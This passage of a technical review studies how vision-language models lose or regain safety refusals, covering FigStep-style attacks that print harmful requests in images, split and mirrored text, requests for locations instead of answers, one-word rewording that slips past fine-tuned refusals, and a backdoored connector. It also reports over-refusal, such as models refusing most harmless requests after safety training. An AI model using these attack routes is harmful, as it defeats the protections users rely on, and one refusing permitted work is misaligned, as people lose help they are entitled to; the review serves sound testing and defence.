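Some of the loss came from bad training data. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training set, some of them jailbreak prompts. Zong and colleagues removed these examples and retrained LLaVA, which recovered only part of the loss.

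Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both the text and the pictures before training. They started from LLaMA-2 Chat, Meta's text model with strong safety training, and tested it every 400 steps. The success rate of attacks using typed prompts rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while scores on ordinary language tasks hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the increase.

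Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, state that fine-tuning damages safety more when developers tune more of the model's parameters. But in one comparison by Zong and colleagues, LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, left LLaVA less safe than full tuning on the same data. The two methods left it about equally safe when the data was cleaned of harmful examples, so LoRA had probably absorbed those few examples more readily. The number of trained weights is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost.

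### Forgetting, or a habit of complying

The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks overwrites what a network learned earlier. Lee, Kim and colleagues support it with measurements showing that training on images substantially changed the model's layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to safety.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*. Training examples with pictures almost never contain a refusal, so the model learns to answer any request that comes with a picture. On this account, it can still recognise a harmful request but has become biased towards complying.

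To test the idea, they took 2,000 harmless examples from a medical image dataset and replaced one answer in each with a short refusal. They added 5,000 ordinary examples and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the mixture. For comparison, they trained another copy on VLGuard, Zong and colleagues' safety dataset, plus the same number of ordinary examples. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep are sets of attacks that put harmful content in the picture.

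| Training added to LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench success | FigStep success | Unsafe typed questions refused | Harmless typed questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 100.0% | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.6% | 0.2% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 77.2% |

Refusals made up 28.6% of the mixture. If LLaVA had only learned to refuse that often, whatever the request, about 70% of the attacks would still have worked and its accuracy on ordinary visual questions would have dropped by 15% to 20%. Neither happened, even though the added data contained no harmful requests. This is good evidence that LLaVA could still distinguish most of the attacks from ordinary questions.

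This evidence isn't conclusive, because the harmless tests in the study don't copy FigStep's layout. The model may partly have learned to refuse unusual-looking pictures. It also answered fewer harmless requests after training. On one set of 1,000, the share it answered fell from 100% to 88.4%, and to 85.9% for the 13B version. The medical examples contained many requests to describe an image, so the training taught the models to refuse some of those requests.

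Refusals of typed questions also recovered less. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna 7B refused 90.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions. LLaVA refused 75.5% and the retrained LLaVA 82.0%, so retraining reversed less than half of the drop, though scoring differed slightly between the studies.

The proportion of refusals mattered a great deal. When Wang, Guan and colleagues instead mixed refusals of harmless requests into the full visual instruction tuning, at 2% of the data, FigStep attacks still succeeded 99.4% of the time and MM-SafetyBench attacks 58.9%, even though 2% was about 13,000 examples, more than six times as many as in the successful experiment. Raising the share to 5% brought no further gain.

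Lee, Kim and colleagues, however, mixed VLGuard, which has only about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, into full instruction tuning, and the success rate of FigStep attacks fell to zero. They used a different base model, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that the content of refusals matters when the training data contains few of them. Compliance bias seems to explain much of the failure on pictures but not all of the loss on typed requests, and developers shouldn't expect a few generic refusals to repair both.

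### What followed VLGuard

VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images. Each safe image comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction, and each harmful image with a single instruction. Zong and colleagues reported that training on it brought the success rates of several attacks close to zero with little or no loss of helpfulness. Later studies confirmed the drop in attack success but found problems with the claim about helpfulness.

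The order of training made a large difference in Lee, Kim and colleagues' experiments. With VLGuard mixed into instruction tuning, attacks through pictures succeeded 3.1% of the time, but typed attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time. With VLGuard as a separate last stage, both rates fell to 0.7%, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions. Its accuracy on one visual benchmark, MME, also fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on two others fell by only three to five points, so a developer who tested only on those two would have missed the much larger loss on MME.

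The over-refusal persists in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless picture requests from 21.0% to 95.0%.

*Safety Mirage* (2025) gives reason to doubt the safety gain from fine-tuning. Changing one word of a question can be enough to get past a fine-tuned model's refusal, because the model has partly learned which question words go with refusals in the training set. A test that reuses the dataset's phrasing would miss this, so testers should reword every request.

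Excessive caution can also be mistaken for poor visual ability. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave models the same pictures and questions with and without safety instructions. With the instructions, the models often declined questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal restored the answers, so the models still had the visual information. A tester who records only accuracy would wrongly attribute the failures to the encoder or connector.

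### Reading text in pictures

The FigStep attack works only on models that can read text in images, a skill an assistant needs to handle photographed invoices. The attack presents a harmful request as a picture of text, alongside a harmless typed question. The language model learned its refusals from typed text, but this request reaches it as image features.

Newer models resist the basic FigStep attack much better than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered every request. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, measured attack success rates of 28.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 4.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. They then tried to improve both models with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's.

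Their 7,192 training examples contain no safety material. The developer gives an instruction, such as to answer in exactly three paragraphs, and the user's request either fits it or conflicts with it. A simple program checks whether the model followed the right instruction, and reinforcement learning rewards the model if it did. In the mixed version of the training set, half of the user requests are typed and half are pictures of text. The researchers also gave the trained models written safety rules during testing, so the fair comparison is with a model that has the same rules but not this training.

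| Model | FigStep | Request split between picture and text | Split and mirrored, of those read | Mirrored text not read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% | 3.6% |
| 4B, safety rules | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 1.0% |
| 4B, safety rules and mixed training | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 8B, original | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| 8B, safety rules | 0.0% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 22.8% |
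| 8B, safety rules and mixed training | 0.0% | 4.4% | 15.3% | 4.8% |

Most of the improvement on the harder attacks came from training examples in which the picture's instructions conflicted with the developer's. A 4B model trained only on pictures whose instructions agreed with the developer's also reached 0.0% on FigStep, but it failed on 22.6% of the split requests. Testing on FigStep alone would not have shown a difference between the two kinds of training.

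The benefit was smaller for a model operating websites, where the success rate on harmful tasks fell from 23.2% with the rules alone to 18.0% after training. But training also lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 82.6% to 79.1%. After training, the model answered 87.2% of the harmless prompts in a typed jailbreak test, compared with 91.2% with the rules alone and 96.0% originally.

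On mirrored text, training the 8B model gave a worse overall result than using the rules alone. The untrained model with rules couldn't read 22.8% of the requests and complied with 10.6% of the rest, or 8.2% of the total. The trained model failed to read only 4.8% but complied with 15.3% of the rest, or 14.6% of the total. Training improved the model's reading of the attacker's text more than its judgement about which requests to refuse.

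Repeated attempts also help the attacker. With three tries at each split request, the success rate against the trained 8B model rose from 4.4% to 7.0%. In some failures, the model identified the conflict in its written reasoning but still gave the harmful answer. The automated judge agreed with human raters on 80% of a sample, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The ranking itself is a problem for the office assistant. Sansoterra and colleagues used two levels and told the model to treat instructions in pictures as part of the user's input, so a sentence that a stranger printed on an invoice would have the same authority as the employee's instructions. The developer would need a third, lower level for text inside documents, and these experiments don't test one. The team also trained the model only on clean black type, so crumpled receipts remain untested.

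### Requests for a location instead of an answer

New kinds of output can create attack paths, just as new kinds of input can. Many models can now mark a point or draw a box on a picture, and an office assistant might use this to click a button in a screenshot. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair differ only in whether they ask for a written answer or a location.

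Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average refusal rate on directly harmful requests was 62.9% when the models were asked for a written answer and 19.4% when they were asked for a location. On questions inviting a stereotype about someone in the picture, the rates were 75.9% and 16.7%. Every model refused less often when asked for a location, in every category. Claude refused most often overall, but its refusal rate on requests about physical danger fell from 86.0% for written answers to 39.6% for locations.

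VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before answering. On the stereotype questions, this reasoning favored refusing 64.5% of the time, yet the model marked somebody in over 99% of cases. This resembles the compliance bias of visual instruction tuning, in that examples that teach a model to draw boxes give it no practice in declining to draw one.

Safety instructions in the prompt didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning on refusals in the location format worked much better, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on the directly harmful requests from 9.7% to 96.5% without hurting its ability to locate ordinary objects. The encoder and connector stayed frozen, so the improvement came entirely from changes to the language model.

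### Robustness to altered pictures

A model's refusals can improve while its resistance to altered pictures weakens, or the reverse, so one can't be used to measure the other. Li and colleagues used MABA, their attack for products whose parts are unknown, to study which training choices are associated with robustness. They concluded that models were more robust when they had more trainable parts and less robust when they were trained for a wider range of tasks.

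The first conclusion rests mainly on three versions of BLIP-2. In the ordinary versions, the developers had trained only the connector. The versions in which they had also trained the encoder, on captions from the COCO image dataset, lost less performance under attack. The researchers also compare InstructBLIP, whose whole Q-Former was trainable, with MiniGPT-4, which had a single trainable linear layer and did worse.

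But the test images and reference captions also came from COCO, so the extra training changed both how many parts of the model were trained and how closely its training data matched the test data. An encoder that now differs from its public version may also look robust only because MABA's borrowed patterns no longer suit it.

The results for the seven open models fit the familiarity explanation rather well. The first numeric column below gives the clean CIDEr score, which is higher for captions worded like those in COCO. The other two give the share of each score that the attack removed.

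| Model | Parts trained | Clean CIDEr | Caption meaning lost | Question accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, tuned on COCO | encoder, connector | 150.8 | 27% | 30% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | all | 132.2 | 48% | 26% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | all | 105.2 | 64% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | all | 61.9 | 66% | 32% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | all | 47.6 | 62% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | all | 46.5 | 67% | 35% |
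| MiniGPT-4 | one linear layer | 44.9 | 74% | 35% |

The models whose clean captions most resemble COCO's lost the least captioning performance. The number of trained parts doesn't predict the ranking, since BLIP-2 ranks first with a frozen language model. Its lead also disappears on question answering, assuming those scores come from the same caption-tuned version. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but the results give little reason to unfreeze an encoder for security.

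The conclusion about breadth has a more basic problem. It treats LLaVA-OneVision as a model focused on single pictures and contrasts it with rivals that also learned from video and from several pictures at once. But earlier in the paper, Li and colleagues list LLaVA-OneVision among the models whose developers added those kinds of data. The contrast fails unless they tested an earlier single-picture checkpoint, and they don't say whether they did.

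LLaVA-OneVision lost less on both tasks than Phi-4 and MiniCPM-o, which started from the same encoder. Its language model and training data also differ from theirs, so either could be the cause. A proper test would be to fine-tune one model on COCO twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, then attack each version directly and score it on images from another dataset.

### The older dispute about multi-task training

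Computer-vision researchers argued over a similar question before these models existed. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Mao, Gupta and colleagues trained networks on up to 11 tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. One shared network fed a separate output network for each task.

Their argument starts from how strongly a tiny change in the picture can raise the model's error, averaged over M tasks. Each task has a direction in which the change hurts it most. If these directions differ, a change that hurts one task does little to another, and the average moves less. When every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ between its directions, their theorem reduces to

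vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0), vulnerability is half what it is with one task. With four tasks at ρ = 0.5, it falls only to 0.79 of the one-task level, and adding more tasks never brings it below 0.71. Four copies of one task (ρ = 1) do not reduce it.

The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to spoil all the tasks together. Someone who alters an invoice cares only about the total, so the other tasks don't hinder the attack. In experiments, Mao and colleagues tested attacks on a single task and still found gains from multi-task training, which in the best cases were 6 points in labelling objects and 23% less error on other tasks.

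Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, replied that adding tasks blindly gives "a false sense of robustness" and that the choice of tasks matters. *GAT* (2023) then combined selected extra tasks with adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images. On a chest X-ray dataset, this raised the area under the curve for attacked images from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 83%. Well-chosen tasks can therefore help, at least alongside a defence that already works.

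None of this transfers directly to the office assistant, which gives all its answers through one language model. If its encoder is frozen, teaching the language model ten more tasks also doesn't change the encoder's weak directions. If a supplier claims that broad training makes a model robust, the buyer needs to test that claim on the task they care about.

### Models trained on all kinds of input from the start

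Joint training from the start may not avoid these problems. InternVL3 comes closest to this approach in the MABA experiments, since its developers mixed text and image data throughout training, and it lost about as much under attack as Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 did. However, this result provides little evidence about models built as a single network, because InternVL3 still has a separate encoder and a language model from the Qwen family.

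A model trained from scratch on all modalities has no safe text-only predecessor whose refusals later training could erode. Its developer adds safety training afterwards, and that training can still favour typed requests and written answers. Without a predecessor as the most convenient baseline, testers should compare the model's refusals before and after safety training, across every type of input and output.

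### A before-and-after test

The developer should save the original text model and then a copy after each training stage: connector training, visual instruction tuning, each new group of tasks, and any safety training. Copies saved partway through a long stage also help, as Lee, Kim and colleagues showed by testing every 400 steps. A buyer who receives only the finished product can usually still compare it with the published text model.

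1. Write several hundred harmful requests relevant to the product and a harmless twin for each, with similar wording. Reword both, so that no single phrase decides the result.
2. Present each request in every available form: typed alone, typed beside a blank picture, typed beside an unrelated photograph, printed in a picture, and spoken. Where the model can mark locations, ask for that as well as for a written answer.
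3. Keep the system prompt, the sampling settings and the way of attaching pictures fixed. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals depend on how the image is attached and on irrelevant properties of the image, so a change in either could pass for an effect of training.
4. Check separately whether the model could read or hear the request. Report harmful answers as a share of all requests and as a share of those it understood.
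5. Count refusals of the harmless twins in every form.
6. Attack each saved version afresh, with full access to its weights, instead of reusing patterns made for another version.

The scoring method has to stay the same for every version, since phrase matching and an AI judge can disagree about what counts as a refusal. With paired results, the tester should look at the requests on which two versions differ. Suppose only the old version refused 20 of 500 requests, and only the new version refused another 5. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in a thousand.

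The pattern of results usually points to the cause.

| Result after training | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers to typed requests with no picture | Loss of earlier safety behaviour | Safety examples in typed form; an earlier checkpoint |
| Typed refusals hold with no picture but fail beside a blank one | Compliance bias linked to pictures | Refusals among the picture examples |
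| Refusals hold beside a blank picture but fail when the picture contains the request | Reading skill has opened a new path | Training on conflicts between instructions; a filter on text read from pictures |
| Written refusals hold but requests for a location fail | Safety training missed a form of output | Refusals in that form |
| Clean accuracy holds but accuracy under direct attack falls | Lower robustness to altered pictures | Comparison of encoder and connector across versions |
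| More refusals of harmless requests | Excessive safety training | More harmless examples that resemble harmful ones |

The developer can find which tasks caused a change by retraining the model with one family of tasks removed at a time, such as reading text, captioning or marking locations. Shayegani and colleagues did this with their safety data. When they removed the refusals in location form, the model refused 1.8% of directly harmful requests for locations, compared with 9.7% before training on the safety data, so the remaining safety examples, all in question form, had made that failure worse. When they removed the question-form examples instead, location refusals stayed high, but the model refused 55.0% of harmless picture requests on a separate benchmark, compared with 24.7% with the full mixture.

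Removing a task family also shrinks the training set and changes the proportion of refusals in it. The developer should replace the removed examples with ones from the remaining families, keep the number of refusals constant, and repeat each run with different random seeds. If two families teach the same skill, as reading receipts and reading charts may, removing only one may change nothing, so the developer should also do a run with both removed.

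Many developers cannot afford full retraining for every family. They can instead start each run from the last checkpoint before multi-task training and use a smaller sample of the data. They should then confirm the main finding with one full run, because short fine-tuning and full training can give different safety results, as they did for the refusals added to LLaVA.

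## Testing the assembled model and tracing failures to a part

The office assistant can still give harmful answers even if its decoder, encoder, connector and language model have each passed their own tests, because no component-level test covers everything one part may send to the next. The developer therefore also needs end-to-end tests and, when one fails, a way to find which part to repair.

### Why parts that pass can fail together

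The argument has four premises:

1. A component-level test uses a limited set of inputs, usually the kind that the tester expects the part to receive.
2. In the assembled stack, each later part receives whatever the part before it produces, which may lie outside that set.
3. An attacker chooses the file, so an input that ordinary use would almost never produce can arrive every day.
4. Some harms are visible only in the final answer, so no single part has a test for them.

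Passing every component test doesn't guarantee that the assembled model will answer safely. Suppose a photograph contains a harmful request, as in FigStep. The encoder and connector pass if they preserve the printed words, and the language model passes if it refuses the same request when typed. The assembled model may still comply with the request in the photograph, because the refusal test used only typed words.

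The argument would fail if the developer could show that every possible file leads to a connector output for which the language model always gives an acceptable answer. Separate tests of the parts would then cover the whole stack. Software engineers do give such guarantees between parts for simple properties, such as the size of a decoded picture, but nobody knows how to describe the set of safe connector outputs for a large language model. How common joint failures are doesn't follow from the premises and has to be measured.

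Multiplying the pass rates of the parts gives a rough estimate of the stack's pass rate. Three parts at 99% each would give 0.99³, or 97.0%. This assumes that the parts fail independently, although a blurred photograph can make several fail at once. The error is small here, because the stack's pass rate would lie between 97%, if no two parts failed on the same file, and 99%, if all three failed on the same files.

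The bigger problem is that the three figures describe different inputs. The encoder's 99% may come from photographs and the language model's from typed requests, and these can't be combined into a pass rate for photographed requests. The stack can also succeed when a part fails, for example when the language model uses context to correct a misread word. An attacker who finds one file that works can send it every time, so the pass rate on that attacker's files is zero.

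### Harm from harmless inputs

Compositional harm comes from combining inputs that are each harmless alone. In an example from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), the picture is a view from a rooftop and the text asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together they suggest that the user may be considering suicide, so a cheerful answer could do serious harm. Filters that check the picture and the text separately would correctly pass both.

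This work's benchmark, SIUO, has 167 cases written by people and 102 produced with AI help, in nine areas such as self-harm, crime and privacy. For the AI-assisted cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o 2,000 ordinary pictures and got 1,019 questions, because the model refused the rest. They discarded questions that led to an unsafe answer even without the picture, which left 964, and human reviewers kept 102 of those. The safety filters of two commercial services rated about 95% of SIUO's inputs safe.

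Human judges then rated the answers of 15 models from 2023 and 2024 to the 167 human-written cases. The filters had accepted nearly all the inputs, but GPT-4V, the best model, answered only 53.29% of the cases safely, and 13 of the 15 models scored below 50%.

Many of GPT-4V's safe answers were bare refusals, which are little help to someone in distress, so SIUO also reports the share of answers that were both safe and effective. GPT-4o scored 46.71% on this measure and Gemini 1.5 scored 45.51%, as graded by an AI judge. With 167 cases, the margin of error is about ±7.6 percentage points, so the gap is too small to rank the two models. Test cases written with AI help were easier. Gemini 1.5 answered 74.51% of them safely, compared with 52.10% of the human-written ones, so a developer who enlarges a test set with AI help may raise the score without improving the model.

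Some of the labels are open to dispute. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) mentions a SIUO case in which a picture of yarn accompanies a question about a gift for a mother, and the supposed harm is a gender stereotype. SIUO's two outside reviewers disagreed with only 1.8% of the cases, but their task was easy because they saw a safety warning and only had to pick the safe answer from a safe and an unsafe one. A reviewer who saw only the picture and question might not have noticed any risk.

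A newer and much larger benchmark points to the same weakness. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examines combinations of real photographs and text. The 2025 preprint describes 8,187 cases in 15 categories of harm and tests of eleven models. According to *VLSU Plugin*, documentation from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, models often exceeded 90% accuracy on single inputs but fell to between 20% and 55% when they had to consider both together. In 34% of the errors, the model had classified the picture and the text correctly on their own. The other errors presumably involved a mistake about at least one input, so separate tests would have given some warning of most failures, but not of that 34%.

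Many older attack sets do not test for compositional harm. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) denotes SIUO cases as SₜSᵢ → U, in which safe text and a safe image lead to an unsafe output. It denotes FigStep as SₜUᵢ → U, in which the image is unsafe, so a good image filter could stop the attack. A high score on FigStep is therefore little evidence about compositional harm.

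Researchers sometimes disagree about which inputs count as harmless on their own. The SIUO paper lists the images in MM-SafetyBench as unsafe, while Ren and colleagues list them as safe. Anyone who reports a result on compositional harm should state the standard they used to judge each input harmless.

Harm can also come from splitting a request. In one task of *UniSAFE* (2026), the picture contains part of a harmful instruction and the text contains the rest. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) covers sets of pictures that are harmless individually but harmful together. It pairs 1,434 such sets with as many safe ones to check whether a model finds harmful stories in innocent pictures. Li and colleagues' survey extends the idea to backdoors that need one trigger in the picture and another in the text. A tester who tries one trigger at a time would never activate such a backdoor.

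*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tests assistants that also accept sound. It converts the same 972 requests into 24 forms of text, picture, video and audio, for a total of 23,328 cases. Because each request appears in every form, a difference between two forms can't come from a difference in subject. Safety weakened sharply in complex combinations, and in most models audio-visual inputs caused the most failures. However, converting an openly harmful request doesn't test compositional harm. *MCBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take vision, audio and speech together, distinguishes its task from Omni-SafetyBench's for a similar reason.

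Developers still need these tests after adding a guardrail, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) has a separate category of safe pictures paired with safe questions, and a developer can run such cases with the guardrail on and off. *Omni-UBench* (2026) has more than 183,000 samples of text, image, audio, video and their combinations. Its tests of 15 models and guardrails showed that existing guardrails still have difficulty detecting harm hidden across inputs and are too sensitive to certain wording.

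### When one input gives the answer away

A model can also score higher on a badly designed benchmark by attending to wording. If a question about a picture of a poison bottle already contains the word "poison", the model can refuse without processing the picture, so the result doesn't show whether it understands the picture and the question together.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, checked five public benchmarks for such shortcuts and found one in each. They measured the shortcuts with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that used only the pictures' colour statistics scored 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware. In MSSBench, each of the 578 pictures appears with several requests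 but always has the same label, so a model could memorise the pictures and ignore the words.

The researchers next paired harmless and harmful questions with the same photograph, so that only the words could reveal the label. A classifier applied to the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.9390 with the photograph and 0.9645 when a plain grey image replaced it.

Their solution varies the scene and the request together in groups of four.

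| | Asks for a description | Asks how to prepare and serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | harmless | harmless |
| Spoiled food | harmless | harmful |

A rule based only on the picture gives both spoiled-food cases the same score, so it ranks the harmful one first only half the time. A rule based only on the words has the same limit. AUROC would hide this weakness. The picture-only rule would still score (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 0.83, because it ranks the harmful case above both fresh-food cases and ties it with the other spoiled-food case. Testers should therefore count how often the harmful case ranks first within its group.

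Classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B scored 95.8% and 93.0%. They still scored 93.0% and 85.9% when the researchers processed the picture and the text separately and joined the results, so the higher scores don't prove that the models combined the inputs. The classifiers also transferred badly, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67 on other benchmarks, so a developer can't train one on public data and rely on it to filter invoices.

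An easy check is to run every benchmark three times: as published, with the picture replaced by a plain grey one, and with the question replaced by a neutral one. If replacing one input hardly changes the refusal rate, the benchmark measures the model's response to the other input.

### Scoring the answers

The scoring rule can reverse a result. A common rule counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Ren and colleagues instead classify each answer as a refusal, a failure to follow the instruction, or a successful attack. An AI judge then rates, on a five-point scale, how fully each successful attack serves the harmful request, and they convert this rating to a score from 0 to 1. These are their results on SIUO, with partial refusals shown separately.

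| Model | Refused | Partly refused | Didn't follow the request | Answered | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 6% | 10% | 2% | 83% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 5% | 3% | 89% | 3% | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4% | 19% | 25% | 52% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3% | 14% | 2% | 81% | 0.86 |

Llama mostly gave irrelevant replies, and two ways of scoring them give misleading results. Its attack success rate would be 92%, the worst of the four, if every answer other than a refusal counted as a successful attack, but it would be 97% safe, the best of the four, if every failure to follow the request counted as safe.

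The three-way scheme still requires judgement. In many of its irrelevant replies, Llama declined to identify a person when the request had nothing to do with identity. The judge was told to label any irrelevant reply as a failure to follow, even if it sounded like a refusal. Ren and colleagues also class partial refusals as refusals, although some contain part of the requested help. A cautious tester would report partial refusals separately, as in the table. The harm scores also need checking, because one published total, 1.43, is outside the scale.

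Incoherent output creates a similar error. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed LLaVA-1.6-13B by pruning or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Developers use both methods to cut costs. The test set, VLMSafe-420, pairs each of 420 harmful inputs with a harmless counterpart. An AI judge sorted the responses into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent output.

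| Version | Genuine refusal | Breakdown | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Pruning half the model's weights made it refuse far less often and produce more nonsense. It gave fewer harmful answers overall, but the harmful share of its coherent answers rose from 61% to 72%. A developer who counted only harmful answers would wrongly conclude that pruning had made the model safer. A later repair that restored coherence but not refusals could bring the harmful answers back.

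The tester should first ask the office assistant to repeat the printed or spoken request, in a separate session so that the repetition doesn't affect the test. For each combination of inputs, the report can then give four outcomes (refused, answered harmfully, misunderstood, broke down) alongside refusals of the harmless counterparts.

### How many combinations to test

A model that accepts n kinds of input can receive 2ⁿ − 1 combinations containing at least one of them. Text, images and audio give seven: each kind alone, three pairs and all three together. If the office assistant performs six tasks, such as summarising, reading a total and drafting a reply, the tests have to cover every combination with every task.

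| Kinds of input | Combinations | Cells with six tasks | Trials at 300 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image, audio | 7 | 42 | 12,600 |
| Text, image, audio, video | 15 | 90 | 27,000 |

At a minute per answer, a human reviewer would need 210 hours for the smaller plan and 450 for the larger. The developer can drop cells that make no sense, such as reading a total from a photograph when there is no photograph. But the table omits inputs with several pictures and doesn't distinguish an employee's upload from a stranger's attachment. Adding harmless counterparts would double the number of trials.

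The figure of 300 comes from the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. A cell with no failures in 300 trials therefore has a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. With one failure the bound is 1.6%, and with two it is 2.1%.

A 1% failure rate may still be too high, since it would mean 50 bad answers a month if employees send 5,000 requests of that kind. The 1% bound also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 80%, 300 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 1.25%.

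The bound also does not hold for all cells at once. A cell that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials, so if all 42 cells failed at that rate, about two would show no failures by chance. To claim with 95% confidence that all 42 cells have failure rates below 1%, the developer would need about 670 failure-free trials in each, or about 28,000 in total.

The rule of three applies only to requests drawn at random from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who adapts to the assistant's answers and searches for requests that make it fail. Wang and colleagues' poisoned connector never produced the planted sentence on unaltered inputs, so it would pass 300 ordinary trials with a bound of 1%, even though their triggers worked almost every time. Even an unskilled attacker can succeed through repetition. If each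 attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 92%. Measuring resistance to attack requires a separate test in which skilled people try to break the assistant with a fixed amount of time and access, and the report should state how much of each they had.

A developer who can't run all 27,000 trials has to test a sample of the cells, and choosing them at random is risky. If one of the 90 cells is faulty, a random sample of 20 misses it 78% of the time. Pairwise testing is more efficient. If each kind of input counts as either present or absent, 12 well-chosen cells can include every pairing of two inputs and test every task both with and without each input. That takes 3,600 trials, at 300 per cell. But it would miss a failure that occurs only when a picture, a recording and one particular task are combined, unless that cell was among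 the 12.

A sensible compromise for the office assistant is to test in two rounds. In the first, the tester runs 30 trials in each of the 90 cells, or 2,700 in total. If a cell has no failures in 30 trials, its failure rate is probably below about 10%. That is a loose limit, but 30 trials are enough to find badly broken combinations. In the second round, the tester runs 300 trials in each of the 20 cells with the most failures or the most serious consequences, such as those in which a stranger's attachment can lead to a payment. This round needs new cases because the worst results of a small first round are partly bad luck. The whole plan takes 8,700 trials.

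### Finding the part responsible

When the assembled assistant fails on a file, the tester can keep that file fixed and change one part of the assistant at a time. It is better to do this with a group of failing files, because a single answer may vary from run to run.

| Change | Likely location of the fault if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Type the printed or spoken words instead of sending the file | The reading of the file, or the language model's treatment of words that arrive this way |
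| Supply a picture already at the encoder's input size | Resizing |
| Load the encoder from before its last training stage | That stage of encoder training |
| Load a connector that someone else trained on trusted data | The original connector |
| Load the language model from before visual instruction tuning | That tuning |

A replacement part has to work with the parts around it. A connector trained for one encoder will usually produce nonsense from another encoder's features, so the harmful answer may disappear only because the assistant no longer works. The tester should first confirm that the altered model still answers ordinary questions. FARE encoders are convenient replacements because they work with the original connector.

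Changing one part at a time can also assign blame wrongly. Suppose the developer has upgraded both the encoder and the language model, and the four possible stacks have these failure rates:

| | Old language model | New language model |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 2% | 3% |
| New encoder | 3% | 20% |

Each upgrade alone adds one point, but both together add 18. A tester who upgrades one part at a time would blame the last 17 points on whichever part was upgraded second. Only a test of all four stacks shows that the fault lies in the combination. The developer can then repair whichever part is easier to change.

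Another method, activation patching, keeps the parts and replaces some of the values that pass between them. The tester runs a harmful and a harmless input, saves the internal values from one run and inserts some of them into the other. If the answer changes, the inserted values affect it. But replacing the connector's entire output doesn't show which part was at fault, because the language model then receives the other picture in full and the answer changes in every case.

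This probably explains a puzzling result in Elluru and colleagues' study. Patching the connector affected refusals more than patching any other component they tested, with an average recovery of 0.461. But after they pruned half the weights in the connector alone, the model still gave genuine refusals 35.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% before pruning and 32.6% after pruning randomly chosen components. Of the 420 pairs in their test set, 194 (46.2%) differ in the picture and the others only in the text. The recovery score is therefore about what we would expect if patching the connector swapped the whole picture in those 194 pairs and did nothing in the others. The connector carries the content that the model refuses, but its high score doesn't show that it determines whether the model refuses.

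### Where refusals depend on the language model

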